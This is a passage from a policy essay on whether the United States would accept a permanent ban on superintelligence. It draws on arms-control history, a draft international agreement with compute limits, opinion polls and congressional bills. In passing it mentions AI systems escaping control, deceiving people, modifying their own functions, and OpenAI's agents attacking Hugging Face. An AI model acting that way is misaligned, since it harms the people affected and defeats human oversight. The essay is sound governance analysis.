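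The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how a permanent limit can end. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, later one, for defence against long-range missiles. If neither country could protect its cities, each would expect retaliation for any attack and would not need more missiles to get through the other's defences. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty had no end date but let a country withdraw in response to extraordinary events.

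In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which ended in June 2002. He argued that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that were acquiring missiles. The Soviet Union had given way to a much weaker Russia, and missile defence looked more achievable than in 1972. The United States had accepted the limit when the two countries were roughly equal and abandoned it when it was far ahead. The superpower agreements of the Cold War therefore give little reason to think that a larger lead makes a country more willing to accept a permanent limit.

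### The conditions behind a permanent ban

These cases suggest five conditions that made it easier for the United States to accept a permanent limit. The table applies each condition to superintelligence, first if its makers could control it and then if they could not.

| Condition | In the earlier cases | If people can control superintelligence | If they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon adds little to what the country already has | Met by biological weapons and orbital bombs; not met by the atomic bomb in 1946 | Not met; it might outdo every existing weapon | Met; nobody could use it as a weapon |
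| Copies would help weaker countries more than the leader | Met by anthrax, which was cheap | Partly met; it will be expensive at first and cheaper later | Met; each copy would add another chance of catastrophe |
| The country can survive cheating, or can see it from a distance | Nuclear weapons still deterred the Soviet Union; instruments could detect atmospheric tests | Not met; a secret project might win everything | Not met; a secret project might harm everyone |
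| Useful related work can continue | Vaccine research, underground tests and ordinary missiles | Met for weaker AI | Met for weaker AI |
| The country can leave | Most of the treaties have a withdrawal clause | Met, but leaving could restart the race | Met, but a government that doubted the danger could leave |

The first condition depends most on whether people could control superintelligence. Danger alone has never persuaded the United States to give up a weapon permanently. It still has thousands of nuclear warheads, which could kill hundreds of millions of people, because successive governments have believed that they control the weapons and that the weapons protect the country. Nixon gave up biological weapons largely because they seemed useless as well as dangerous. Officials who expect to control superintelligence will compare it to nuclear weapons, while those who agree with Yampolskiy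 that it can't be controlled will compare it to a biological weapon that infects the army using it.

Most officials are probably somewhere in between. An official who thinks there is an 85% chance of keeping control would still see superintelligence as an extremely useful weapon and would give little weight to the biological precedent. Supporters of the primacy doctrine assume that the winner stays in control, so they have no reason to think the first condition is met.

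Meselson's argument about cheap copies is more promising because it can persuade even an official who expects to keep control. It fits superintelligence imperfectly, because anthrax was cheap from the start, while the first superintelligence would probably need data centres that only a few companies can afford. Meselson wanted the United States to keep that kind of expensive weapon for itself. But training costs have been falling fast, and Chinese developers say they can usually copy a proven method within months. If both remain true, the country that builds superintelligence first will soon have shown many others how to do it.

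The third condition is a problem for supporters of a ban, whether or not they think superintelligence can be controlled. The United States could do without inspections in 1972 because a hidden Soviet programme could not defeat it. A hidden superintelligence project might defeat it, or the system might escape and harm everyone. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need inspections and limits on research, the two provisions that the superpowers removed from the British draft.

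### What a draft agreement would prohibit

Scher and colleagues included both provisions in the draft agreement that they published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It sets limits on how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs:

- Training with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
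- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Training with less than 10^22 FLOP would be free.

Companies had already released models trained with more computation than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

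To enforce the limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's leading H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at half their theoretical speed, they would need roughly two to four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, depending on the numerical precision. A developer who wanted to break the limit quickly would need many more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

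The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think they have no choice. Without this ban, the limit on training would only postpone superintelligence. If researchers kept cutting the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, after about 15 months a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit. After a little over four years, training that needed no approval could produce what the agreement forbids today.

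Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Insiders exposed the Soviet programme, which gives this idea some support, but the first important insider came forward 17 years after the treaty, which would be far too late for AI.

Companies might also resist inspections. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because it doubted that inspectors could verify compliance and wanted to protect defensive research and confidential business information. Meselson thinks the drug industry's objections were partly a misunderstanding. The head of Merck told Meselson that he would have welcomed inspectors in the company's factories, where there was little to hide, but not in its research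 laboratories. This distinction would not help AI developers, because inspectors would need to see how they train their models, which is one of their most valuable secrets. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms agreements, but an effective ban would stop developers from building it.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that could also include other powerful countries. Members could impose sanctions on a country working towards superintelligence and, if those failed, take other steps to disrupt the work. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the draft does not ask the weaker country to stop first. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures to build confidence and share information, and adding the stricter limits later.

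The ban could last for decades, but it is not meant to be permanent. World leaders might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of several years of solving the problems they set out to solve and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Leaders might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and governments could easily end the halt early if alignment turns out to be easier than expected.

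Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement might collapse. A government that suspected another of secretly building superintelligence could decide it was safer to leave and build its own. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country that left could start large training runs quickly. If countries had instead destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, one that left might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to react. Scher and colleagues chose the less drastic version so that people could keep using existing AI.

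### Would a ceiling freeze the American lead or erase it?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Whether that is true depends on where governments set the limit and what they count as the lead.

A limit above the best existing models would erase the American lead in capability once Chinese developers also reached it, perhaps six to 12 months after the Americans on Amodei's estimate. If the limit were below the best existing models, as in the draft, American companies could keep using the large models they had already trained, while no Chinese company could legally train one of the same size. For the first few years, such a limit might preserve the American lead more effectively than export controls do.

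The freeze probably wouldn't last, because spies could steal the American models, inspectors could learn how companies built them, and Chinese developers could train smaller models within the limit on the output of American ones. If the agreement lasted for decades, the United States would probably lose most of its lead in capability, so "cedes" seems too strong for the first years but about right after that.

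The United States would keep other advantages much longer. If both countries had equally capable AI, America's larger computing infrastructure would let it run perhaps 10 to 100 times as many copies of it as China could, on the Chinese executives' estimate, which would matter a great deal for business, science and defence. It would also keep its capital markets, alliances and armed forces. Superintelligence might make all of these advantages less important, so the country with the most of them takes a particular risk by building it.

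During the Napoleonic Wars, the British government paid the American inventor Robert Fulton to develop underwater weapons. By Fulton's account, the admiral Lord St Vincent made this argument when he called the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of warfare that the country in command of the seas did not want and that could end its command.

The American advantage in chips is less secure than it looks. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining, and China would probably ask for an end to export controls before it signed. Chinese inspectors would also know the location of every large American data centre, which would make them easier to attack if the agreement broke down. American negotiators could try to keep the controls, but Baruch's experience suggests that a rival will not accept a permanent limit that also keeps it behind.

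St Vincent was right about Britain's interests, but Britain could not stop other countries from developing underwater weapons, and in 1917 German submarines came close to cutting off its food supply. A country that is ahead gains from a ban on a new weapon only if its rivals obey it too.

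## American opponents of the doctrine

Even if China agreed to a ban on superintelligence, an American president would have to sign it. Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor could drop the doctrine if it is held mainly by his administration, but would probably keep much of it if most Americans share it.

### Opinion polls on slowing down

The best-known poll figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reported in 2025 that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a similar conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Pollsters with no such campaign have since asked about AI in general.

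A survey published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC also found a figure of 64%, but for adults who think AI is developing "too fast", a view people can hold without wanting a ban. Another 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", and 67% of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

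The same survey asked how important various aims should be to the government. Eight in ten adults put keeping AI under human control in the top two categories of importance, according to the pollsters' report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents could call every aim important, so the ranking does not show what they would give up for safety.

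The research firm Public First conducted Politico's September 2026 poll of 2,064 adults online. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative news site The Blaze, reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. People who had voted for the right in 2024 favored a pause by 44% to 40%, and those who had voted for the left favored one by 58% to 28%. The two groups differed less about the danger, and 63% of all respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

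### When the question mentions China

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Voters could choose careful development without having to accept the United States falling behind.

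Opinion was more divided when Politico explicitly raised the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that people were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind". Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. The Blaze does not give the wording of the question on which 48% wanted a pause, so that figure may already reflect worries about China.

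In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,040 Americans. Half thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The more popular answer assumes that the United States could stop China, which is the hardest part of any ban. Even so, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that people did not see stopping AI development as an option.

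CBS News and YouGov found a similar mixture of views among 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The most common preference was to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A country can slow down and stay ahead only if its rival slows down too, or if it slows down by no more than its lead allows. On this evidence, the public's position is closest to rival-contingent restraint.

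Many Americans also doubt that the United States has a lead to protect. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults which country was more advanced in AI, and 36% named China, while 12% named the United States. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) also reports that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. These figures don't show whether people who believe China is ahead want to catch up or see little point in competing.

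None of these results shows whether the race argument changes anyone's mind. A pollster could ask a random half of the sample about a pause, and ask the other half the same question after telling them that China might not pause. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the argument's effect. Comparing Fox's 80% with Politico's 48% can't measure it, because the questions and samples differed and the polls were nine months apart.

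The polls also don't show how much people would sacrifice for a ban, or whether the issue would affect how they vote. Fox found in April 2026 that 51% of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 46% trusted Republicans, a gap within the margin of error (Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In November, voters passed about 33 local measures to restrict data centres, but mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. These measures could slow the building of large data centres, but they don't show support for limiting AI capability.

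### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, announced a bill on 3 September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act three weeks later. Its main provisions are these:

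- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed.
- Developers must stop training, modifying or fine-tuning systems that used at least 10^25 operations in training, until the department has its staff and its safety rules in place.
- After that, companies must submit their plans before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it.
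- People who recklessly break some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.
- The United States would seek international agreements, and use measures such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The ban on superintelligence is permanent, while the halt to advanced training is temporary. Landes points out that Congress would have to pass another law to undo the ban. This gives the ban some protection from a change of president, since no president can repeal a law alone, whereas George W. Bush could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by giving notice.

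*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would set a lower limit on AI than its title suggests. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would ban AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Matching human performance is roughly the definition of AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. If he was right and the bill had been law, the government would have had to supervise the destruction of a product that had just gone on sale.

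The version that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 and 24 September seems to use a narrower definition of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition limited to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Some existing models may meet part of that description, depending on how strictly the department reads it.

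The pause would allow more ordinary AI development than Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because the pause's threshold is ten times higher. On their estimates, a company could still train a model like DeepSeek-R1 under the pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that the head of the department would adjust the threshold every year. Without that power, the pause would cover less and less as training became more efficient.

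Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The President would have to nominate someone to run the department, the Senate to confirm that person, and Congress to fund the staff. If this took 18 months and China did not pause, it would more than erase the American lead, which Amodei estimates at six to 12 months. A president who disliked the pause might also appoint officials who would end it quickly with weak rules.

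Neither the ban nor the pause depends on China's agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, but the bill would bind American developers even if those talks failed.

### Positions in Congress after the elections

Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, then called for the party to put a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". On 22 November she said Congress couldn't wait until 2027. Congress probably won't pass the bill before then, because both versions were still in committee. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so her allies would need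 to reintroduce theirs in January.

Most critics of the White House want much less than Ansari does. In September 2026 the Democratic representative Don Beyer and nine colleagues asked congressional leaders to "urgently advance legislation" on AI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Three Republicans, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, signed the letter. The group wanted stronger oversight, security and transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, but a developer could meet all of those demands and still build superintelligence.

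The letter was nevertheless a break with Republican leaders. Days earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing AI, and that regulation had to be a partnership with the companies.

Republican senator Josh Hawley had gone further in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a federal programme to test advanced systems, including any that match or exceed human cognition in most domains or might modify themselves to escape control. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, officials would also have to propose ways to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously. That monitoring could later help enforce a ceiling, but the bill doesn't set one. The Senate has not debated the bill.

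Several Democrats also criticise Trump's methods more than his goal. Lori Trahan, who signed Beyer's letter, had objected that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. She could support American leadership in AI under such a strategy. People who dislike the Accord because it is voluntary could also support American leadership under a binding version, which would still require only internal controls and audits. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". This comes closer to rival-contingent restraint, although safety standards need not limit capability.

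### Conservatives, employees and Wang

Conservatives who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* include former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. Moore believes that building superintelligent machines is immoral, which would support a permanent ban, since passing a safety test would not make an immoral act acceptable. But the prohibition he signed is conditional, and the Statement's wording does not show how many signatories would object to superintelligence even if it were safe.

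Some people who work on AI support the Sanders and Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and objects to "playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a weaker commitment than the bill's permanent prohibition. The Los Angeles Times reported both statements in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The title of the employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", suggests a milder demand. Amodei later used "pacing" to mean slowing development rather than halting it.

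Alexandr Wang's essay of 22 November, "Superintelligence is Arriving", gives a stronger warning than its proposals suggest. He was responding to a mathematician at Anthropic who claimed to have used Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Wang argued that AI research takes much less intellectual ability than such a proof, so AI could soon automate its own improvement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that nobody had verified the claim. Even if the proof is correct, AI research also depends on experiments and computing power, and Wang listed experimentation among the remaining obstacles.

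Wang criticized colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and consider only how to make it safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He called for the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" but did not propose a ban. In a post the next day, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he praised Meta for delaying its Muse model for months and pointed to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's appeal for laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to help AI improve itself.

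Zuckerberg's idea resembles the limit on computation for AI research that Toby Ord has considered. It might slow progress considerably if it were binding, but Meta would give up little by adopting it voluntarily, because the company makes its money by serving customers.

| Who | What they want | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders, Casar and Ansari | A ban on superintelligence, and a halt to advanced training until rules exist | Permanent ceiling, with a pause |
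| Bannon, Beck and Moore, as signatories of the Statement | No superintelligence before scientific consensus and public buy-in | Conditional prohibition |
| Khanna | An agreement with China on inspections and safety standards | Rival-contingent restraint, if the standards limit capability |
| The employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" | A slower pace, judging by the title | Closest to a pause |
| Beyer's group, including three Republicans | Laws on oversight, security and transparency | None |
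| Hawley | Federal testing of advanced systems | None yet |
| Wang | Different choices by the companies themselves | None that binds anyone |

Only Sanders, Casar, Ansari and the other supporters of their bill are asking for a permanent ceiling.

### The case against a ban

Defenders of the doctrine say a ban would sacrifice large benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). He expects more capable AI to speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and thinks forbidding it makes no sense when politicians are worried about affordability.

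Casar answered such criticism by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. He is right that many useful systems would remain legal, but some discoveries may need models above the threshold, and the clause on precursors could forbid systems far weaker than superintelligence. Castro's objection is therefore stronger against this bill than against a ceiling that applied only to AI vastly better than people at nearly everything.

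James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute adds that a ban would delay innovation and give China an advantage. The second objection is the more serious one for a law that binds only American companies, because such a law would do little about the danger if China built superintelligence anyway. Sanders and Casar's answer is to seek a worldwide ban. American negotiators could use the threat of resuming development to get one, but the bill would give up that threat.

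Sanders and Casar could meet much of the objection to their ban by making it take effect only when China adopted one too. Khanna and Brendan Steinhauser are already closer to that position. Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. He has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. With a conditional ban, however, American companies would remain free to build superintelligence if China refused.

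### What a different president could change

Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, which is an obstacle even to modest measures. Overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers, far more than either party normally holds. The Standard reports that his June 2026 order ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release, whereas Sanders and Casar want to require federal approval for every advanced system.

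Another president might find it fairly easy to require testing or to negotiate a slowdown with China. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, a few Republicans in Congress want binding rules, and politicians who may run in 2028 have begun to publish plans for AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced one the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill.

Even a sympathetic president would find a permanent ceiling much harder to achieve. Many voters want both to slow down and to stay ahead of China, and most of the doctrine's critics in Congress have not asked for any ban. Biden's order on AI also expressed the wish to lead, so Trump did not create it, but he is more personally responsible for treating it as a reason to refuse almost every limit.
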